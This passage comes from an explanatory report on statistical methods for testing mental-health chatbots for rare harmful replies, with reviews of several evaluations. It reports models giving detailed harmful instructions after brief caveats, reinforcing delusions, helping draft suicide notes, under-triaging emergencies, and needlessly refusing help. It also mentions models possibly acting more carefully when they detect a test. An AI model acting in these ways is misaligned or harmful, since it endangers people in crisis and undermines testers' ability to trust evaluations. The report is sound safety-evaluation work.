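Grok-4-fast and GPT-4o-mini had nearly the same mean, but Grok-4-fast gave harmful replies six times as often. GPT-4o-mini lost many of its points for bland replies. It often apologised, said it couldn't provide the help the user needed and suggested a professional, which typically earned a 3. Grok-4-fast's harmful replies tended to open with a brief caution and then give detailed instructions. Across all the messages, Grok-4-fast had the higher mean (4.75 against 4.55), although 2.8% of its replies were harmful, compared with 0.5% of GPT-4o-mini's.

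These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates don't describe current chatbots. *TRUSTMH-BENCH* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later adopted the same scale for a wider test of twelve models, including GPT-5.1.

### Three measures of tail risk

Tail risk is the frequency and severity of the worst outcomes. Testers can measure it in three ways:

- The worst-grade rate is r = W ÷ N, where W is the number of replies with the lowest grade and N is the total number of replies.
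- The worst of k attempts is the chance that at least one of k replies to the same message gets the lowest grade. If each reply fails with probability r, independently of the others, this chance is 1 − (1 − r)ᵏ.
- The average of the worst x% is what financial analysts call conditional value at risk. Testers sort the scores from lowest to highest, keep the lowest x% and average them. If that leaves m scores, the result is (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₘ) ÷ m.

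Suppose two more versions of the invented service each produce 100 graded replies. Version C gets 90 fours and 10 threes. Version D gets 20 fives, 70 fours and 10 ones.

| Measure | Version C | Version D |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Worst-grade rate | 0% | 10% |
| At least one harmful reply in 3 attempts | 0% | 27.1% |
| Average of the worst 20% | 3.5 | 2.5 |

The worst-grade rate is the best of the three for setting a limit, because a developer can convert it directly into a number of harmful replies. The average of the worst x% also reflects replies that are poor but not harmful. On self-harm, Grok-4-fast's worst 10% of replies averaged exactly 1, while GPT-4o-mini's averaged between 1.7 and 2.6. This average can also hide rare failures if x is much larger than the failure rate. If 0.1% of replies scored 1 and all the others scored 4, the worst 5% would average 3.94.

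The chance of failure over several attempts matters because users ask again and many users send similar messages. But failures can cluster on certain messages, just as they can on certain users. If the same messages draw harmful replies every time, Version D's chance of a harmful reply in three attempts could be as low as 10%. Testers can find out whether failures cluster this way only by sending each message many times.

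In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested models on 313 harmful requests, such as how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave one reply to each, choosing the most likely word at each step. After 10,000 replies to each request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Grading errors may account for part of the increase. A grader that wrongly marked one in 10,000 harmless replies as harmful would flag about 63% of the requests at least once, even if the model never gave a harmful answer.

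### What a test with no failures can support

When a test of n conversations finds no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound is the failure rate p at which such a clean run would be only 5% likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. Solving the same equation for n gives the number of clean conversations that a developer needs to support a given limit:

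| Limit on the failure rate | Clean conversations needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The invented service limits critical failures to 0.1%, so it needs 2,995 conversations without one to show that it meets this limit. At ten minutes per conversation, a clinician would need about 500 hours to read them. The same conversations can test the other limits in the severity scale. For example, if they contained 20 or fewer severe failures, the upper bound on the severe failure rate would be below 1%.

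To pass reliably, a system has to be far better than the limit. If its true rate of critical failures were 0.05%, half the limit, it would have only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 conversations without a critical failure. For a 90% chance of passing, its true rate would have to be about 1 in 28,000.

A longer test that allows a few failures is less likely to fail a system that meets the limit. At most one failure in about 4,740 conversations, or at most two in about 6,300, supports the same 0.1% limit. The two-failure plan would raise the chance of passing from 22% to 39% for a system with a true failure rate of 0.05%. The developer has to choose the plan in advance, because extending a test after a failure makes it easier for an unsafe system to pass.

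Repeated testing creates a similar problem. A system whose true failure rate is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing one test, but a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten. A developer that finds a failure and repairs the fault should restart the count with new conversations and report the earlier attempts.

### When the assumptions behind the bound fail

The 3 ÷ n rule assumes that the trials are independent, the cases are realistic and the grading is perfect.

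Testers often break the first assumption by reusing a small number of simulated users. Suppose a developer gets 3,000 clean conversations by running 100 personas 30 times each. If every persona always produced the same outcome, the test would contain only 100 independent trials, and the upper bound would be about 3% instead of 0.1%. If the correlation between one persona's outcomes were 0.2, the adjustment from the non-inferiority section, 1 + (m − 1)r, would be 6.8. The 3,000 conversations would then be equivalent to about 440 independent ones, and the bound would be about 0.7%.

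In *Between Help and Harm*, none of DeepSeek-v3.2's 57 replies to messages about risk-taking, such as dangerous driving, were harmful. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues calculate that its true rate of harmful replies could still be as high as 6.3%. But the model answered only 19 different messages, three times each. If its three replies to a message were always all harmful or all harmless, the upper bound would be nearly 15%.

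Unrealistic cases can do more damage, and a larger sample doesn't help. Suppose a test leaves out one kind of conversation, perhaps the kind in which users disguise their own plans as a story, and it accounts for 2% of real crises. If the chatbot fails half the time in those conversations, its overall failure rate is at least 1%, even after a million clean trials of the other kinds. If s is the share of real crises that the test doesn't represent at all, the bound becomes:

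s + (1 − s) × 3 ÷ n

A developer can't support a 0.1% limit on failures unless its test represents at least 99.9% of crises, because the AI could fail in every crisis the test leaves out. The developer can reduce sampling uncertainty by paying for more test conversations, but it seldom knows what share of crises the test represents.

If a grader misses some failures, the upper bound on the failure rate has to be divided by the share it catches. For a grader that catches 80% of failures, 2,995 conversations with no detected failures support a bound of 0.125% rather than 0.1%.

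### Oversampling and reweighting

If most failures occur in one kind of conversation, a developer can learn more by testing that kind more heavily and then correcting for the imbalance. Suppose users only hint at the danger in 5% of the invented service's crises. The developer tests 1,000 of these hard conversations and finds 8 failures, then tests 1,000 easier ones and finds 1. The raw rate is 9 in 2,000, or 0.45%, but it overstates the failure rate in ordinary use because half the test consists of hard cases. Weighting each rate by its share of real crises gives:

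(0.05 × 0.8%) + (0.95 × 0.1%) = 0.135%

The estimate depends on knowing how common hard cases are. If they made up 20% of crises, the rate would be 0.24%. Oversampling hard cases also makes the measured failure rate for easier conversations less precise. The true rate could be nearly 0.5% even if the test found only one failure in 1,000, so the developer could not yet conclude that the service meets a 0.1% limit.

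Angell and colleagues apply the same idea to a model's replies. For each question, they want to know how often the model gives a harmful answer, which may be far too rare to observe directly. They first make an unsafe copy of the model by shifting its internal activity in a direction associated with harmful output. They collect replies from this copy and multiply each harmful one by a weight, the probability that the original model would write that reply divided by the probability that the unsafe copy would. With k replies, the estimate is:

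(1 ÷ k) × the sum, over the harmful replies, of p_original(reply) ÷ p_unsafe(reply)

For example, suppose 50 of 500 replies from the unsafe copy are harmful, and the original model is 1,000 times less likely to write each of them. The original model's estimated rate of harmful replies is then 50 × 0.001 ÷ 500, or 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 replies from the original model would have a 95% chance of including no harmful ones. This method is called importance sampling. In the experiments, it matched the results of ordinary sampling with a tenth to a twentieth as many replies.

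Angell and colleagues also used the method to study wording. They had another AI model rephrase each harmful request 25 times without trying to trick the model being tested. For one request, the worst rephrasing raised Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of a harmful answer from about 1 in 7 million to 1 in 700. Testing a single wording of a crisis message, even thousands of times, can therefore give a badly misleading result.

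Importance sampling requires access to a model's internal workings, so outside testers can't use it on most commercial chatbots. Angell and colleagues tested it on single questions and on models that don't reason before answering. Testing longer conversations would also require a simulated user to respond to each reply. The method counts only the kinds of harm that the grader recognises, and the questions still have to resemble those of real users.

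### Forecasting the worst case from near misses

A test can also measure the chance of a harmful reply when every reply it records is safe. Two prompts may both receive safe replies, although the chance of a harmful one was 1 in 100 for the first and 1 in 10 million for the second. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these probabilities to predict how likely the riskiest prompt will be to produce a harmful reply after release, when a model receives far more prompts than it did in testing.

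One forecasting method estimates the probability p of a harmful reply for each test prompt and converts it to a score, −log(−log p). It then fits a straight line to the ten highest scores, relating each score to the logarithm of how rare such a prompt is, and extends the line to forecast scores for rarer prompts. The method is based on extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that describes how the largest values in a sample behave as the sample grows.

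A simplified example shows what the line implies. Suppose one test prompt in 100 has at least a 1 in 10⁶ chance of producing a harmful reply, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1 in 10⁴ chance. The exponent has fallen from 6 to 4, or by a third. The method assumes that it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts:

| Number of prompts | Exponent | Chance of a harmful reply from the riskiest prompt |
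|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | about 1 in 60 |

A developer that tested 1,000 prompts once each would almost certainly see no failures. The forecast would still show that some of the next 100,000 users are likely to send a prompt that gets a dangerous response about one time in 60.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler statistical method were too low 72% of the time. The researchers did not test conversations about suicide, and they assumed that users would send the same kinds of prompts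 after release as the test contained.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) got less encouraging results in a later study, *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, which tried the method on real user prompts that a dataset had marked as toxic. They measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 2,050, and the forecast was about 60 times too low.

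The method works only if the scores continue along the straight line and the test set includes the kinds of prompts that turn out to be riskiest. The second condition is hard to meet in crisis conversations. If one crisis in 5,000 is of an unusually dangerous kind, a test of 1,000 has an 82% chance of containing none, but the invented service would get three or four such crises a year. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that if a model's behaviour on common prompts is a poor guide to its behaviour on rare ones, no forecasting method can make up for that.

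One proposal is to train the model so that its worst failures become easier to forecast. In two artificial settings, a password game and a grid with hidden traps, this training reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version reduced it by a median factor of 3.3 for one small model. Nobody has shown that the training works for crisis conversations.

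Until someone does, developers should use the forecasts only as warnings. A forecast above the limit is a good reason to delay a release, but a forecast below it doesn't establish that the system meets the limit, because forecasts can greatly underestimate the failure rate.

### Why testing alone cannot prove extreme reliability

Safety engineers faced this problem decades ago. In 1993, Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical methods can't establish the reliability of software on which lives depend, because the tests would take far too long. Aviation's limit is one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. By the 3 ÷ n rule, supporting a claim that software meets this limit would take three billion hours of testing without a catastrophic failure, or about 342,000 years on a single test system.

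Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined two possible shortcuts. Extrapolating from how failures become rarer as programmers fix faults still required too much testing. The other shortcut was to have separate teams write several versions of a program, so that one version could compensate for another's mistakes. But calculating the combined failure rate requires assuming that the versions fail independently, and demonstrating independence at such low failure rates is as difficult as the original problem. A developer that pairs a chatbot with a separate crisis detector has the same difficulty showing that the two fail independently.

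Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood says the levels of reliability that anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the engineering standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing for safety software but states that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

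A short calculation illustrates how little a clean record proves. Suppose someone starts with no idea of a system's failure rate and treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After n conversations without a failure, the probability that the next m will also be clean is:

(n + 1) ÷ (n + m + 1)

When m equals n, this is almost exactly one half. If the invented service passed a test of 1,500 crisis conversations, the tester could put the probability of a clean first month at about 50%, and of a clean first year at about 8%. Someone with good prior evidence that failures are rare could be more optimistic, but because of that evidence, not the test.

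Chatbot developers have one advantage over aircraft engineers in that they can run thousands of test conversations at once. They can therefore test for a failure limit of 0.1% or even 0.01%, if the test cases are realistic. The largest services need much lower rates. If 1.5 million people a week each had one crisis conversation with a chatbot, a failure rate of 0.01% would still mean 7,800 failures a year. A limit of one in a million would allow 78, but to support it the developer would need about three million test conversations without a failure for every new version.

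For rates that low, a developer has to combine testing with other evidence and protections, such as direct connections to human help that work even when the chatbot misses the danger. The developer should also state the lowest rate its tests support, even if its target is lower.

### What Transluce found in 50,000 simulated conversations

The August 2026 evaluation by Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, is the largest independent attempt so far to find such failures. It used 157 simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, many of them difficult edge cases. They exchanged more than a million messages with models released between May 2024 and July 2026. Automated judges checked the conversations for 14 behaviours that Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts. The effects on people in crisis are well understood for half of these behaviours and less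 clear for the rest.

Transluce found almost no cases in which the newer models endorsed or facilitated suicide, and these models connected users to human support more often than older ones did. The newest models reinforced delusions and mania in roughly 2% to 36% of the simulated conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5.

The near absence of endorsement is good evidence of progress, but it doesn't establish that any one model has a very low failure rate. If Transluce divided 50,000 conversations equally among the 77 variants, each variant had about 650, or roughly four with each of the 157 simulated users. For a variant with no endorsements, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 0.5% if the conversations were independent, and about 1.9% if each user's conversations always had the same outcome. The bound for suicidal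 users alone would be higher, because the 157 also included users with psychosis or mania.

Many of the remaining problems arose when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task. Recent models still helped with a piece of creative writing when the details suggested that it was about the user's own suicide, and they sometimes helped write farewell notes to loved ones. In an earlier example from *Between Help and Harm*, a user who had drafted a "farewell letter" asked what else to do before they were "gone". GPT-4o-mini assumed that they were leaving a job and gave them a checklist for handing over their work.

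Helpful and harmful behaviour increasingly appear in the same reply, according to Axios' *Study* (2026). A model may encourage the user to seek support and still write the harmful material they asked for. A test that only counts referrals would pass such a reply. Sarah Schwettmann, Transluce's chief scientist, told Axios that "there are always going to be failures" and that developers should try to anticipate them instead of hoping to build a perfect model.

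Transluce also compared the consumer apps with the API versions of the same models. It found that, apart from banners showing crisis resources, the apps were not generally safer. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.1 did much better in Claude.ai than through the API. Both results could be correct, because Transluce measured 14 separate behaviours in several companies' models before Fable 5.1 came out, while Anthropic marked whole conversations as appropriate or not. A developer therefore can't assume that an app will be safer than the model behind it.

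Transluce could test the older models only through APIs, because the companies no longer offer those models in their apps. The apps had additional safeguards that may have changed how the models behaved, so the improvement users experienced from the older models to the newer ones could be smaller or larger than the one Transluce measured.

### What simulated users can and cannot show

Besides sparing people in crisis, simulation lets researchers present the same user to many models, or to the same model before and after an update. Comparisons based on real traffic are less clean because no two people have the same conversation.

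Failure rates from simulated conversations are not estimates of how often a chatbot fails real people. If a model reinforced delusions in 36% of conversations with simulated users whom Transluce designed to be difficult, the rate in ordinary use could be far lower. To estimate that rate from the simulations, a tester would have to know how common each kind of user is and reweight the results, as in the oversampling example.

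A simulated user may also behave differently from a person. It might describe its distress more clearly, stay on the subject or accept a referral more readily, all of which would make the test too easy. A chatbot might also recognise an artificial user and respond more carefully than usual. To make its simulated users more realistic, Transluce used anonymised patterns that OpenAI and Anthropic drew from real chats, but it did not receive the chats themselves. This should help most with tests of ChatGPT and Claude, since people may talk differently to other companies' chatbots.

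A developer can check for such differences on a smaller scale by asking clinicians and people who have lived through a crisis to play some of the same users. If the chatbot failed in 1% of conversations with simulated users but 3% of those with human role players, the lower figure would be a poor basis for a release decision.

Testers can't learn from a simulation what a person did after closing the app, and they can't simulate a danger nobody has thought of. Transluce recognised creative writing about a user's own suicide as a separate grey area only during the evaluation. Earlier test sets that lacked such conversations could have produced clean results however many trials they contained. Developers will find some kinds of failure only by auditing real conversations after release.

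## Checking whether failures fall on the most vulnerable users

Suppose 150 of the invented service's 1,500 monthly crisis conversations are with minors, and the chatbot fails in 20% of those and 1% of the rest. That comes to 30 failures among minors and 13.5 among everyone else, so minors have 10% of the conversations but 69% of the failures. The service still passes a 95% reliability threshold because its overall failure rate is 2.9%.

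Medical researchers encountered this problem before chatbot developers did. In 2020, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues described "hidden stratification" in medical imaging, where a model's good overall performance hides poor performance on some groups of patients. One model detected collapsed lungs in chest X-rays well, partly because many of the X-rays showed the drain that doctors had already inserted as treatment. It did much worse on patients without a drain, who were still waiting for a diagnosis. In 2021, Coley and colleagues tested two models that predicted suicide after mental health visits. Both performed well for white, Hispanic and Asian patients but much worse for Black and American Indian patients.

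### Missed emergencies in the ChatGPT Health study

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026. Within four days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, had collected 960 of its answers. They wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood tests. They then sent each of the 60 resulting vignettes (short written cases) 16 times, varying four details:

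- the patient's race, Black or white
- the patient's sex
- whether the patient passed on a misleading remark, such as a friend's assurance that it was nothing serious
- whether something like a lack of insurance made it hard to get care.

ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency. Three physicians had already decided which level was right, and for half the vignettes they accepted either of two neighbouring levels. The results for the other half were:

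| Correct advice | Vignettes | Answers | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 128 | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 51.6% | – |

Only 9% of ChatGPT Health's 480 answers were not urgent enough, but these included 33 of the 64 answers about emergencies. In those 33, it told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

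Those four vignettes covered only two conditions. ChatGPT Health underrated an asthma attack in 28 of 32 answers and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, in 5 of 32. It made no such errors in 128 answers in a supplementary test of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta. Adding those answers to the original 64 would lower the failure rate from 52% to 17%, so the rate depends heavily on which emergencies the testers chose.

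### Crisis banners, race and sex

ChatGPT Health can show a banner that links to the 988 crisis line. Researchers tested seven scenarios about suicidal thoughts, each in two versions with 16 variations per version, and the banner appeared in 41 of 224 answers. In one scenario, the patient had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared all 16 times when the message described only symptoms, but never when it also included normal test results, which have no bearing on the danger.

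Ramaswamy and colleagues also report, on weaker evidence, that the banner appeared more reliably for patients who had not thought of a method than for those who had. According to the counts in the supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), the banner appeared in 16 of 96 answers (17%) when the patient had a method in mind and 25 of 128 (20%) when the patient did not. A single scenario produced 23 of those 25. The counts are good evidence that the banner was erratic, but not that it favoured people at lower risk. ChatGPT Health also always advised the patient who mentioned pills to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, so patients could still get a referral when the banner didn't appear.

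Neither race nor sex had a statistically significant effect. In cases that needed care within 48 hours or sooner, the advice was not urgent enough in 19 of 112 answers to Black patients and 16 of 112 to white patients. The counts for women and men were also 19 and 16. However, the true racial gap could plausibly be from 8 percentage points in Black patients' favour to 14 points against them. The researchers would have needed about 2,900 independent answers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of 2.7 points, the size observed. The prompts also stated race only for Black patients, so the test compared a stated race with an unstated one.

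In borderline cases, the misleading remarks raised the share of changed recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%, although 30 of the 32 changed recommendations were still clinically acceptable. People whose families play down their symptoms may therefore be a group worth testing separately.

### OpenAI's reply and a retest

An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". The company argued that ChatGPT Health is built for conversations where patients answer follow-up questions, according to Medical Economics. It added that only a limited number of users had access while it worked on safety and reliability.

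Reviewers raised related objections in the published peer review file for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. One thought the prompts were unlike anything a real patient would write, and also pointed out that if varying race, sex and the other details hardly changed the answers, the researchers had not really run 960 separate tests. This matters most for the emergencies, where 64 answers came from two conditions.

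Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, put the same 60 vignettes to six other models. The original prompt had required a single letter from A to D and ruled out clarifying questions. The retest varied both the wording of the case and the form of the answer, and the share of emergencies that the models underrated changed greatly:

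| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies underrated |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter, with an explanation | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter only | 21% |

In the rewritten cases with free-text answers, the AI graders placed the advice for every underrated emergency in the 24–48 hour category. But much of that advice told the patient to be seen the same day, and to go to the emergency department if, for example, their blood sugar was high. About 60% of all the free-text answers to rewritten cases depended in this way on something the patient still had to check or report, and a one-message test ends before the patient can reply.

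The retest is a strong reason not to treat 52% as the rate at which ChatGPT Health fails people in emergencies. But it doesn't show that the product is safe, because the researchers couldn't test it in their region, where it was unavailable. They also used only one of the 16 variations of each vignette. On those same four messages, ChatGPT Health had underrated one emergency.

When the asthma vignette contained only symptoms, the six models sent the patient to the emergency department in at most a third of their answers, and this weakness persisted in every format. A physician who audited some of the free-text answers doubted that this patient, who could still speak in full sentences, needed to go. Whether the models failed this group therefore depends partly on a clinical judgement that experts disagree about.

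OpenEvidence, a tool made for physicians, did better on the same benchmark (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026, *OpenEvidence Errs on the Safe Side in a Structured Test*). According to Weilnhammer and colleagues, it underrated the urgency of 12.5% of the emergencies, and all of those errors came from the versions without test results.

### K-Bench and rising severity

*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) found much steadier performance as danger increased. The study tested 33 models in 125 configurations, each combining a model, its instructions and its reasoning setting. Each configuration talked with the same 200 simulated patients for up to 20 turns. Of those patients, 160 faced a low, high or imminent risk from at least one of suicide, self-harm, domestic violence or substance misuse.

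An AI grader scored the conversations on a scale of 0 to 100. The average score was 96.81 for low-risk patients and 96.38 for those at imminent risk. The drop was similar between patients with one risk (96.89) and those with all four (96.40). Vowels and colleagues conclude that the leading models maintained high performance as severity rose.

The small drop in the average score doesn't rule out a serious problem. If missing a crisis lowered a conversation's score by 20 points, a 0.43-point drop would equal one extra missed crisis in about 47 imminent-risk conversations. Scores were lower at imminent risk for 84 of the 125 configurations, more than the half expected by chance. But all the configurations were tested with the same patients, so the results are not independent.

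The overall score also combines seven dimensions, and models did very well on most of them. They averaged 99.8 for clinical judgement but 79.9 for exploring the risk, which includes asking how immediate the danger is and what might protect the person. The weakest configuration scored 22.1 on exploring the risk. A model can therefore sound supportive without finding out how much danger someone is in.

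### Why the two studies differ

The two studies differ in how visible the danger was. In K-Bench, a patient at imminent risk has a clear intention, a plan, access to means or some other sign of immediate danger, so the more severe cases can also be easier to recognise. In the other study, ChatGPT Health missed none of the textbook emergencies, but the asthma patient was in serious trouble and didn't look it. ChatGPT Health's explanations treated the patient's ability to talk normally as reassuring, although a blood test suggested that breathing was starting to fail.

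The studies also measured different things. One counted how often the advice was too weak, while the other averaged scores, so good marks for empathy could offset poor questioning. K-Bench does not penalise a model for steps that a conversation never reached, such as making a safety plan. This is fair to the model, but it leaves those steps untested when several risks emerged and time ran out.

ChatGPT Health had to answer from a single message, whereas the models in K-Bench could ask questions. But a restrictive format can't explain everything. Weilnhammer and colleagues also used single messages and a nearly identical four-level scale, and their 15 chatbots missed only 5.5% of psychiatric emergencies. However, the messages in that study contained every fact needed to judge the urgency, and the study didn't test ChatGPT Health.

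Finally, K-Bench tested models through APIs, including several released after January, and did not include asthma, diabetes or any other purely physical emergency. Both results could be true, because models may be reliable with people who make a psychological crisis clear and unreliable with people whose physical emergency is still developing.

### People who hint at danger

If visibility matters that much, evaluators need to measure a separate failure rate for people who disclose indirectly. One relevant test is mpathic's mPACT, discussed earlier. Fifty licensed clinicians designed its suicide role plays, which ran for 10 to 15 turns each, according to Axios. mpathic's *New AI Benchmarking Reveals Leading AI Chatbots* (2026) presents mPACT as a way to assess how models recognise risk and interpret context, and whether they avoid harm.

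GeekWire reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash handled obvious warning signs well but was weaker on subtle early ones. GPT-5.2 was best at avoiding harm but was not always proactive enough. All the models did worst on eating disorders, because users often present dangerous behaviour as dieting, discipline or a health goal, all of which many people admire.

All the models that Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues tested handled indirect or ambiguous signs of risk poorly. Axios also describes research in which leading chatbots got better at detecting overt suicidal intent but still struggled with subtle cues over longer periods. A developer that tests mostly explicit statements would miss people who signal risk indirectly.

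### Psychosis, adolescents and other languages

In the psychiatric triage study, the chatbots missed only emergencies that were not mainly about suicide risk, a group few testers would think to define. They missed none of the six suicide-focused emergency vignettes in 89 attempts, but missed the emergency in 23 of 326 attempts (7%) at the other 22. The patients whose urgency they underrated included someone who had barely eaten for five days because of panic, a person with dementia and sudden delirium, and several people with psychosis or mania.

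The chatbots' explanations often stated that the person could no longer stay safe, but justified a lower urgency by citing the lack of suicidal intent or violence. One chatbot recommended care within 24 to 48 hours for a man with a knife who had tried to break into a neighbour's home while hearing voices that gave him commands. A chatbot that responds well to suicidal users may therefore still be unsafe for people with psychosis. Transluce's evaluation also found that newer models almost never endorsed suicide but reinforced delusions and mania in up to 36% of conversations.

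The Youth AI Safety Institute found that ChatGPT for Teens missed about a quarter of warranted referrals, but a result from teenage accounts alone can't show whether teenagers fare worse than adults. To find out, testers would need to send the same messages from teenage and adult accounts. They would also need messages that adolescents might write, since a teenager may describe a crisis through slang, a joke or a story about a friend.

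For people who don't write in English, the main problem is a lack of data. DistressBench and K-Bench used only English conversations, so neither supports any claim about Spanish or Yoruba speakers. Mount Sinai mentions children's care and non-English use as areas for further research on tools like ChatGPT Health. Translating an English test is a reasonable start, but a literal translation may miss the idioms people use to express despair, and the helpline number in the model answer may be useless in another country. Clinicians who speak the language would have to write some of the cases.

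### Naming the groups and sizing the test

A developer should name the subgroups before seeing any results. If it chooses them afterwards, it can merge a group with poor results into a larger one, or stop reporting that group's results. The list should draw on clinicians, earlier incidents and people who have lived through such crises. It should include types of conversation as well as types of user, such as conversations in which users disclose a risk indirectly.

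Each group then needs its own minimum, and the test must include enough conversations with the smallest group to check it. If 30 conversations with one group produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is still 9.5%, which is too high to show that the chatbot meets even a 5% limit for that group. Each group needs as many failure-free conversations as the whole service would, which is 299 for the 1% limit on severe failures and 2,995 for the 0.1% limit on critical ones.

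Sampling crises at random is a very inefficient way to reach those numbers. With invented shares for each group, the service would need:

| Group | Share of crises | Real crisis conversations a month | Random crises needed to include 299 from the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minors | 10% | 150 | 2,990 |
| People with psychosis or mania | 5% | 75 | 5,980 |
| Spanish speakers | 2% | 30 | 14,950 |
| Spanish-speaking minors | 0.2% | 3 | 149,500 |

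A developer should instead set a quota of 299 for every group and reweight the results when it wants an overall rate. Each quota should include many personas, since repeated runs with the same few add little information.

Even careful studies fall short of these numbers. In the psychiatric triage test, seven of the 15 chatbots recognised all 28 emergencies, but the 95% interval for each still included miss rates of up to 12.3%. Dividing the emergencies into smaller groups would make the intervals wider.

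### Many comparisons and overlapping groups

Testing many groups makes false discoveries likely. If a chatbot served every group equally well, 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, would have a 64% chance of showing at least one difference. One alarming difference in the ChatGPT Health paper could be a false positive of this kind. In the ketoacidosis vignette with test results, ChatGPT Health underrated the emergency in 4 of 8 answers to Black patients and 1 of 8 to white patients. If race made no difference, chance would still divide the five errors at least that unevenly, in one direction or the other, about 28% of the time.

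Ramaswamy and colleagues planned eight tests and corrected for multiple testing with the Holm method, which multiplies the smallest p-value by eight, the next smallest by seven, and so on. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were really none. After the correction, the effect of misleading remarks remained significant in borderline cases. In clear cases, the p-value for their effect rose from 0.11 to 0.76.

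Such corrections prevent false claims of unfairness, but they also make real unfairness harder to detect. When the harm is irreversible, a developer should check whether the upper confidence bound on each group's failure rate meets the minimum reliability threshold, because the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that a group is safe.

That check doesn't need a correction for multiple testing if the product has to pass in every group. If one group's true failure rate is at or above the limit, the product has at most a 5% chance of passing that group's test, so its chance of passing every test is also at most 5%. However, this rule can reject good systems. A chatbot with a 90% chance of passing in each of ten groups has a 35% chance of passing in all of them, if the results are independent. Larger tests that allow a few failures would reduce this problem without relaxing the limit.

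Groups overlap, so the problem in the opening example can also occur within a single group. Suppose 15 of the 150 monthly crisis conversations with minors are in a language other than English. If the chatbot fails in 20% of those 15 and 1% of the other 135, the failure rate for minors is again 2.9%, so a 5% limit for minors would not reveal the high failure rate in languages other than English.

Nobody can test every combination of user traits, since just ten yes-or-no traits produce 1,024 combinations. K-Bench crosses every mix of four risks with three levels of mental clarity, which gives 48 combinations, but 200 patients spread evenly across them would leave only about four in each. A practical plan is to set minimum reliability thresholds for the main groups and for a few overlaps that clinicians consider especially dangerous. The developer can then search the remaining failures for clusters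 and test any it finds on new conversations.

### Vulnerability that nobody can see

Many users never reveal their age, diagnosis or history. In a simulation, the tester knows that a persona is 14 or has psychosis even if the persona never mentions it. Testers should include personas who don't disclose these facts, and report the chatbot's failure rate with them separately from its rate with personas who do. If the chatbot does well only when users state their age, a separate teenage mode will protect few of the teenagers who don't state theirs.

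A developer can also limit the harm to groups it has never identified. If the overall failure rate is p and a group accounts for a share s of the crises, that group's failure rate can't be higher than

p ÷ s

With an overall rate of 2.9%, a group with a tenth of the crises could have a failure rate of up to 29%. To guarantee that no group of that size exceeds 5%, the developer would have to bring the overall rate down to 0.5%. For a group with 1% of the crises, the overall rate would have to be 0.05%. The guarantee is hard to achieve and holds only if the test represents those users, but it doesn't require anyone to disclose anything.

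When a chatbot can't tell who is vulnerable, the safest policy is often to give everyone the protection that the vulnerable group needs. Asking a direct question about safety is a minor inconvenience for most adults, but restrictions that would seriously inconvenience other users are harder to justify this way.

### Whether equal minimums withhold a useful service

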